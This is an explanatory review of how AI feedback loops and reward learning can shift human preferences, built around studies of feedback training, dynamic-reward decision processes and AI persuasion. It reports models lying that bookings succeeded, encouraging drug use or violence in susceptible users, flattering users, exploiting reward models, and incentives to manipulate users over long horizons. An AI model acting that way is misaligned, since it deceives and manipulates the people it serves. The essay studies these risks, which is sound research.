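Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through a third-party website. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in this tree. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

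If chatbots make their users more alike, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time. The evidence was mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The feedback loop also implies that diversity should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend did turn downwards at all three version changes in the data. Results on the other measures were mostly consistent with this for two of the changes but unclear for the third.

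A change in who was using the site could explain these turns. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity, date, language and other factors. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). All six measures also come from the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

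Even a clear result would fall far short of giving a carry-over factor for preferences. WildChat records which subjects people raised but not which answers they liked. Someone who finds a new version better at one kind of task may bring it more of those tasks, which would narrow her topics without any change in her views. Anything else that changed around the same date could also produce a similar turn. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

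The version changes also can't isolate the loop's effect, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways, including its abilities and style, and any of these might affect what people write. Testing for carry-over would require two versions that differ only in whether an earlier model had influenced the people whose judgments were used in training. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are in the best position to run randomised experiments.

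### Retraining on simulated feedback

Several papers from 2026 run the whole loop with simulated users. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures, keeping only those a simulated user had selected. The user started out liking aeroplanes, and their taste moved towards whatever the model produced. Aeroplanes went from about 10% of the pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user started out liking cats, cats came to dominate instead.

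Changes in the user's taste explain little of this collapse. That taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% over the whole experiment, and Wei and colleagues found that varying this rate did not prevent the lock-in. The main cause was that each model started from the previous one, so almost the same preference acted on the pictures 20 times.

RLHF could push a policy further toward the favoured answer with each generation, even if preferences were fixed. With a penalty weight of 1 and a constant reward gap of 0.1 between two answers, a policy that starts evenly split chooses the favoured answer 52% of the time after one generation. If each new policy starts from the last one, this rises to 73% after ten generations. A developer can avoid this buildup by starting every generation from the same base model.

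Real data also helped. When 90% of the training images came from a balanced set of photographs, the generator's output stayed balanced whatever the user first liked. With 50%, aeroplanes did not take over completely, but the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks had each fallen from about 10% to between 5.9% and 7.7% by round 20. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data guarantees a single final outcome, but their condition is too conservative to be a practical guide. With this experiment's settings, the selected pictures would have to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data.

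The danger is probably smaller than simulations with a single user suggest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reports that retraining can preserve diversity when the people who select the outputs have different preferences. But having several models can create new problems. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when models train on one another's outputs, selecting more of one model's data by human preference can make that model less aligned with its users in the long run. A company's raters may also bring habits they picked up from a competitor's chatbot.

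The judgments can drift even if nobody changes their mind, because models can attract different people. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained identical copies of a model on simulated feedback, 90% of which came from Democrats for one copy and from Republicans for the other. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree. The copies gave different answers 12–41% of the time, depending on the model family. Gentler training reduced this to 3–4% in the two families tested.

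Törnberg and colleagues used these results to simulate 5,000 people choosing repeatedly between four models, each of which learned from its own users. Small political differences between the models grew if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly to feedback. Otherwise, the pull of a shared baseline kept the differences small. To choose realistic values for the simulation, the researchers drew on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans' party support predicted which chatbot they picked. Some plausible values made the differences grow, while others kept them small.

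The loop depends on people switching chatbots in response to the differences this kind of feedback produces, but nobody has shown that they do this. If they do, pooling feedback from all users before training would break the loop. In a test with a smaller model, pooling cut the disagreement between the two copies from 31.9% to 3.8%.

### What lowers the carry-over factor

Some influence fades by itself, which lowers p. This helps most when people have long breaks from the system, and less with a daily assistant, whose next answer may renew the effect before it wears off. The effects of a single conversation can last, too. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which reductions in conspiracy beliefs persisted for at least two months.

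Friends, news and direct experience also pull people away from a model's influence. Tomašev and colleagues calculate how much this matters in the opposite case, where an assistant holds people to their past values while their circumstances change. With the default settings of their simulations, a person without an assistant lags 20 time steps behind their circumstances, and a person with one lags 40. Doubling the pull of circumstances would cut the lag with an assistant to 20, and making the assistant update its picture of the user five times as fast would cut it to 24. In each case the lag levels off.

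Faster updating does not always help, though. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study an AI system that learns from a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it. Some ways of weighting the groups in the population reliably improve what it learns across different social networks, but only if the system updates slowly enough.

The two models reach different conclusions because they assume different things about outside information. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, circumstances keep correcting people, so a faster assistant picks up the corrections sooner. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone receives one piece of private information, only at the start, so a faster system mostly picks up the effects of its own influence. Frequent retraining is therefore safer where users keep learning from experience. For example, someone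 who follows travel advice finds out whether the hotel was good, but someone who gets used to a chatbot's tone may never receive a comparable correction.

Developers can lower e by recruiting raters who have used AI very little. Such people are likely to become scarcer, and they may differ from users in other ways, such as age or interests. They also aren't fully shielded from AI influence, because they talk to people who use chatbots and read what those people write. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues more generally that filtering AI-generated text out of training data and commissioning new human data both assume that human behaviour free of AI influence still exists to be sampled.

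Keeping judgments from before the first model also lowers e, but it brings back the lag from background drift. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and c = 0.4, using pre-AI judgments for half the data would cut the long-run induced drift from 0.30 to 0.10. If preferences drift by 0.02 a month for unrelated reasons and the old judgments are two years old, however, they add an error of about 0.24, which could outweigh the 0.20 reduction in induced drift.

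Old data are also useful only if they were clean. Hardt calculates how fast an initial error fades when a language model trains on its own output plus some fresh human data. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. If the developer also keeps all earlier data, and the first dataset was as large as each later addition, about 77% remains.

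Rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion avoid the loop. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how much its users have come to admire the model's coding style. Qiu and colleagues list abilities that models acquire independently of humans, along with people's own fact-checking, among the forces that work against lock-in. Such rewards can correct a model that has learned to give popular but false answers. But they don't determine how blunt, warm or long a correct answer should be, so the carry-over factor for those qualities still depends on the people who judge them.

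## Does training over longer interactions turn a small error into an incentive?

When influenced users judge answers for the next model, the drift in preferences they pass on is a side effect, because training doesn't reward a model for having caused it. Training over longer interactions can add that reward. If an answer changes how someone scores later answers, and training counts those scores when rewarding the earlier answer, then training favours answers that change the person in ways that raise those later scores.

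Suppose flattery costs an assistant 0.5 points on the first turn, because the user wanted a straight answer, but makes the user score every later answer 0.1 points higher. Over H turns, flattery changes the total by

−0.5 + 0.1 × (H − 1)

Flattery is a net loss in conversations of up to five turns and breaks even at six. It gains 0.4 over ten turns and 9.4 over a hundred. Unlike a random error, an incentive doesn't shrink with more data. More data makes the training algorithm better at finding the flattery.

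H is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose reward a system is trained to increase. Many training methods also give later rewards less weight. If each turn counts for 20% less than the one before, the later gains always add up to less than 0.4, so flattery never increases the total weighted reward. If each turn counts for 10% less, the later gains can approach 0.9, and flattery again increases the total in a long enough conversation.

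### A decision process in which the reward can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each next situation, and a reward function R. The system tries to maximise its total expected reward over H steps. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

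M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, so the system's action a can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in state θ gives to a step. People can also score steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, someone can object today to how a system would treat her next year, even if by then she would welcome it.

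A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's scores, including beliefs and moods, because existing reward learning methods can't separate these from preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences the reward if the person's cognitive state develops differently than it would have under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the reward in this way. The definition includes accidental side effects and influence that people would welcome. It is hard to apply to a chatbot, since "doing nothing" could mean staying silent, refusing to help or not existing.

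### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state.

Let doing nothing score 0. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step then earns

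−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The system loses 100 at a horizon of 1, breaks even at 2, gains 100 at 3 and gains 800 at 10. Only the first exposure gets a bad score, because it is the only one Bob doesn't want at the time.

The calculation scores each step by Bob's state at that moment. The natural Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, whereas the conspiracy theorist would want the system always to show it. No policy is best by both standards, so the result depends on which standard the training uses.

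| Whose scores count | A similar training practice | Total after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | Training a recommender on clicks, or a chatbot on ratings of each turn | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | Training on ratings of whole conversations | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Bob at the start, in his natural state | Learning a reward model once, then training on long conversations | −100 | −200 | −300 |
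| Bob at the start, already a conspiracy theorist | The same | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The matches with real practices are loose. They assume, for example, that the record of an interaction reveals everything relevant about the person's state.

If Bob gives his scores at the end, the system can be rewarded for influencing him even at a horizon of 1, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles this case if we treat each piece of text in an answer as a step. The rater scores the answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have changed their judgment. They use this to explain why RLHF can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

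### What the horizon theorem proves

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for scores given at each step. It covers decision processes with finitely many situations and actions and exactly two reward functions. Every action must have a certain outcome, and once the person has changed there must be no way back. Compare two long-run averages:

- the best reward per step that the system can earn without ever changing the person
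- the reward per step that some policy earns after changing them

If the second average is higher, then at any sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

This is because the system loses reward only while making the change, but earns a higher average reward forever after. If the change loses 100 units of reward in total and then adds 0.5 per step, the system makes up the loss after 200 further steps. A smaller gain per step would also make up the loss, but it would take longer.

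The theorem's conditions exclude most real cases. People have more than two states of mind, respond unpredictably and often change back. Even Bob doesn't meet the conditions, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. The result for him comes from the direct calculation instead. The theorem also doesn't apply if changed people are harder to please, and the horizon it requires could be longer than any developer would use.

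### When a short horizon does the harm

A longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score at first but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later scores.

Suppose news scores 2 and clickbait scores 3, but clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, and a disillusioned user gives every later item 0. At a horizon of 1, the system chooses clickbait. At a horizon of 2, starting with clickbait totals only 3, while news followed by clickbait totals 5. A system that replans at every step with a horizon of 2 therefore always shows news. If the interaction has a fixed end, however, clickbait still scores higher on the last step, when there are no later items to affect. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

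In some cases, influencing the person yields more total reward than leaving them alone only at medium horizons. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone yields a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them yields −10 on each of the first two steps, 9 on the third, and 1 less on each step after that.

| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
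| 3 | −11 | 3 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

A developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive at either and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

Most products also allow several kinds of influence at once. A recommender with a longer horizon might stop recommending clickbait but learn to make its users addicted, which takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to learn. No horizon is therefore safe for every product.

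### Holding the first preferences fixed

The third row of Bob's table seems to support the stationary-preference assumption. If a developer learns Bob's preferences before the system influences him and never updates that estimate, the system gains nothing by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

In the fourth row, if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him believing them. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would try to revive it, because it still scores its actions by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. As with fresh judgments from influenced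 users, learning his preferences again later may not help.

A system can also entrench preferences by limiting what people try. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player enjoys carrying either onions or plates, and doing either job makes the player like it more. Suppose a player who cares only about plates is about to carry an onion because it is on the way. This would help the team's score but also make the player start to like carrying onions. A robot that maximises the player's original preferences has a reason to block the way, since time spent carrying onions counts for less under those preferences.

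Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can even give a system an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every day of it at −10.

A frozen reward model may not hold users' initial preferences fixed, because its input includes the conversation so far, which can reveal a lot about the user's state. If users rated answers turn by turn, a model fitted to those ratings learns how people score answers both before and after being flattered. Its scores then change as users' evaluations change, even though the model itself is fixed. A policy trained on simulated conversations could therefore learn to flatter users early on, even if no real users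 take part in that training.

Comparisons between replies also leave out how satisfied the user is overall. This doesn't matter in single-turn training, where the policy can't choose which message it receives. But over several turns, each reply affects what the user writes next, so the policy may steer towards conversations that the reward model happens to score highly, even though no rater compared those conversations. Ratings, or comparisons of whole conversations, would supply the missing information. But they would also include any lasting effect of flattery on the user's scores, so training would reward that effect.

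### Models trained on user feedback

The best-known experiment on these incentives is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the feedback, then collected more from conversations with the updated model.

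Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Users who wanted to book a ticket disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

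The model could also learn to treat users differently. In one test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them such encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The users' average preferences would have been a poor guide to this risk.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

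These experiments show that optimising for user feedback can produce manipulation, but they provide little evidence about long horizons. The model replied only once in the therapy conversations, so it could not earn a later reward by changing the user. Instead, it exploited wishes the simulated users already had. In the case closest to Bob's, the model replied twice. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but argue that a model could learn to identify the few users who would respond this way.

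They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so they concluded that their method was too weak to test the idea properly.

### Longer training since 2024

Training over many turns can now improve AI agents considerably. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than from consistently better individual actions. The same abilities would help a system influence someone over a long conversation, such as by trying a new approach when the first one fails. But the study measured only how well agents did at tasks and didn't test their effects on people.

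In a closer test, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot that wrote up to four replies per conversation with a simulated patient. When the reward model was the only source of reward, its scores kept rising, while performance on MindEval, a separate evaluation, improved at first and then declined. The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient a list of options. Single-turn training had produced some of the same habits. The chatbot still exploited the reward model over the longer horizon, but there is no sign that it learned to change the patient for later gain. In the flattery example, four replies would have been too few for such a change to increase total reward.

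Long-term effects may also be too small to learn from. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tested several ways of choosing a chatbot's replies in simulated dialogues. Picking the reply with the best predicted effect on long-term retention (whether the user keeps coming back) hardly helped, because the candidate replies differed so little in their predicted effects. The selected reply had a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 when replies were picked using a score that combined several signals from the user's behaviour. Picking replies by the combined score also raised predicted retention more than twice as much.

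An incentive can thus exist in theory but be too weak for training to find. This is somewhat reassuring about very long horizons, but less so if developers replace the distant goal with immediate signals that predict it. Rewarding those signals can itself cause harm. When the researchers rewarded the chatbot only for longer user messages, signs of distress rose and users began to ruminate.

Developers have another reason to prefer immediate signals. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of human preferences for conversations that include images, contains judgments of both single turns and whole conversations. Modelling the single-turn judgments was generally more effective than modelling the whole-conversation ones. But adding up turn-level scores from the users themselves would resemble the first row of Bob's table, where influence becomes advantageous at the third step.

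### Assistants that remember

Some assistants now remember users between conversations. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the goal of long-term personalisation as optimising one user's experience over "days, months, or even years".

Memory already makes some assistants more sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 queries, with and without stored information about the user. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five, although the models still failed in about 30% of cases on average. Some of those failures may be judging errors, because the AI judge was given the memories even when the model was not, and may have counted an answer as pandering to a belief that the model had not been given.

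*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls the problem memory-induced sycophancy and tests whether assistants know when to use, limit, update or ignore what they remember. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests for persistent sycophancy in self-improving personal agents and recommends treating memory as part of safe deployment.

None of these benchmarks shows that training gave an assistant a reason to change its users. Memory lets the effects of an answer last longer and helps the assistant recognise what a particular person responds to. But the horizon depends on which rewards training counts. If training rewards only the next reply, the horizon is one reply, even for an assistant with years of notes.

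But that horizon can be longer than it looks. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often not obvious whether a system is short-sighted. For example, a company might train on single replies but release whichever version has the most users returning after three months. The company would then be selecting for effects that take three months to appear, even though each training step covers only one reply.

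### One fixed taste in a larger situation

Economists have a defence of fixed preferences that seems to avoid all these difficulties. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that it is useful to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their view, when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or knowledge before concluding that tastes have changed.

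Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker say that people have a constant taste for music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and "music capital", the skill they have built up by listening. If a novice needs an hour to get the appreciation that an experienced listener gets in 20 minutes, the experienced listener will consume more appreciation without having a stronger taste for it.

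They explain heroin use in the opposite way. People value euphoria, but each dose reduces their capacity to feel it, so they need more heroin to get the same euphoria. If their demand for euphoria falls only slightly as a result, they use more heroin while enjoying less euphoria.

Advertising works by changing what buyers know. If an advertisement convinces buyers that a $100 coat brings twice as much prestige as they had thought, the price of a unit of prestige halves. Buyers then want more coats, although their taste for prestige is unchanged.

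A reward learner can do the same by treating the person's state as part of the situation. One fixed function then covers both versions of Bob. Showing conspiracy theories to someone in the natural state scores −100, and showing them to a conspiracy theorist scores +100. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we choose how to score a whole history of interaction, we can in principle turn any dynamic-reward process into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, if necessary by including the whole history in the situation.

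This is often the right approach. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and declines another has not changed her values, and Carroll and colleagues agree that calling this a change in reward would be strange. A traveller who learns that a hotel is fully booked still wants what she wanted before. In such cases the developer should give the reward model the missing information and enough data to learn what difference it makes.

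### Predicting Bob's scores and deciding which ones count

The defence is hard to refute because, when someone's choices change, we can almost always add another variable to the situation and say that the underlying taste stayed the same. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask economists to judge it by how well it explains behaviour. In Musgrave's terms, that makes their thesis closer to a heuristic assumption than to a claim that preference change is negligible.

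Reward learning needs more than a function that explains behaviour well, because the system also acts on that function. The function for both versions of Bob may predict his scores perfectly, but a system trained to maximise those scores over three or more steps will still turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and more accurate predictions will make it do so more reliably.

Adding Bob's state to the situation also doesn't determine whose scores the function should contain. We could score each step by his state at the time, by his first state or by his last. All three give a fixed function over the larger situation, but they reward different behaviour. People who make this defence usually choose the first option without arguing for it.

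A defender might reply that Bob's scores must be wrong. If he really objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first exposure far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that followed. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and each version of Bob could keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

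Better numbers might not settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would favour nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone, yet a method that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

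False beliefs raise the same problem. In Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, prestige becomes cheaper for buyers who believe the advertisement, "correctly or incorrectly". That explains why they buy the advertised coat, but a system that maximises buyers' perceived satisfaction would gain as much from a convincing lie as from the truth. The developer could prevent this by scoring outcomes according to what buyers would think if they knew the facts, but that again means choosing whose evaluation counts.

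*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also takes Carroll and colleagues' work to show that once preferences can change, the goal of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal allows only policies that every version of the person likes at least as much as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only such policy is to do nothing, which keeps Bob away from conspiracy theories but leaves Diana on the couch.

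## How far can current AI systems move what people prefer?

An incentive to change users is harmful only if the system can change them. Researchers have tested whether systems can do this on tens of thousands of people, but they mostly measured something other than the preferences that reward learning uses.

AI might change someone's opinion on an issue, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. It might also change how much she wants to use AI, for instance to talk about her divorce, or which of two AI answers she prefers. Only her judgments of answers enter reward data directly, but the other two can affect the data indirectly. A rater who has come to support a higher minimum wage may prefer answers that defend it, and people who use a chatbot more have more chances to rate it.

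### When the model is told to persuade

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three studies, 76,977 British adults took part and 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

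The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models, to find out what makes AI persuasive.

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
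| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training it to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

The reward model for persuasion is a form of reward learning in which the reward is a change in someone's opinion. The researchers fitted it to 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people, then used it to choose, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one it predicted would change a person's mind most. Those conversations and a measure of how far people's opinions moved were enough to make models more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

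*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign advertisements. In the first study, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The second study tested newer models on 6,157 Americans, with each model arguing against the participant's view on tuition or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people taking its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with changes in average agreement.

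The instruction to use facts raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8.3. After eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters improved only to 9.7.

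AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

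The effect extended to small amounts of real money in another experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

### What remains months later

Most of this influence fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations.

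| | Effect at the time (points) | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI no longer donated a detectably larger share of it. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as in the main experiments.

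Together, the two studies suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. About 39% of the effect remained after one month and 14% after ten, which implies a loss of about 60% in the first month and then about 11% a month. These are rough estimates, since the studies used different models and issues. The slow phase matters most for reward learning, because persuasion can affect the next model only if it lasts until developers collect the next judgments.

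Moral judgments may recover more slowly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people judge violations of moral norms more leniently or more strictly, depending on which way it argued. At least two weeks later, the effects had grown. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one, which suggests that many didn't notice its influence. If so, they could hardly have objected to it at the time, and asking users whether an assistant has changed them may be a poor test of its influence.

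### When people just use it

Month-long trials are closer to everyday use because the AI isn't arguing for anything. Most of them test whether using AI makes people want more of it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI acts like a friend. They made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

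After four weeks, people who had used a relationship-seeking version of the AI were more interested in AI companionship than people who had used a relationship-avoiding version, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. They were also sadder about the conversations ending, by 6.0 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and letting the AI remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

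A trial conducted with OpenAI found a similar change in whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some participants personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about anything. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, a human, or both.

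| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone in the trial used AI, so the overall rise could partly reflect a wider trend. The difference between topics is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the topics at random. A month of AI use made people want to confide in AI only when the conversations were personal. But the results cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked talking to a chatbot every day were probably more likely to drop out.

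Sycophancy slightly increases demand for advice from AI. In the main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with an AI for three weeks or had no AI conversations. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among those whose AI agreed with them than among those whose AI stayed neutral. People whose AI agreed with them were also less satisfied with their social lives, by 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility, time spent with other people or how well people felt that others understood them.

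These trials mostly measured what people said they wanted, which may not match what they later do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had played the games again. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. This trial was much smaller than the others, and word games are a demanding comparison, but it is evidence that a few weeks with a companion chatbot do not reliably create a habit.

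### Preferences between answers

Far fewer studies measure preferences between AI answers, the kind that reward learning uses. The four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues provides some of the best evidence, because participants rated how engaging their AI was after every conversation. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two, and that difference didn't change over the month.

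This is induced drift in something very close to reward data, and it goes against the model's usual behavior. Developers who trained on ratings from the first day would overestimate how much regular users like friendliness. If they then collected new ratings from people who had used the friendly model for a month, the next reward model would give friendliness less weight, which in this case would partly correct the mistake.

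The people were tiring of the friendly AI even as they became more interested in AI companionship. A company that trained on their ratings would make its assistant less friendly over time. If it instead chose models by how often users came back, it might make the assistant friendlier.

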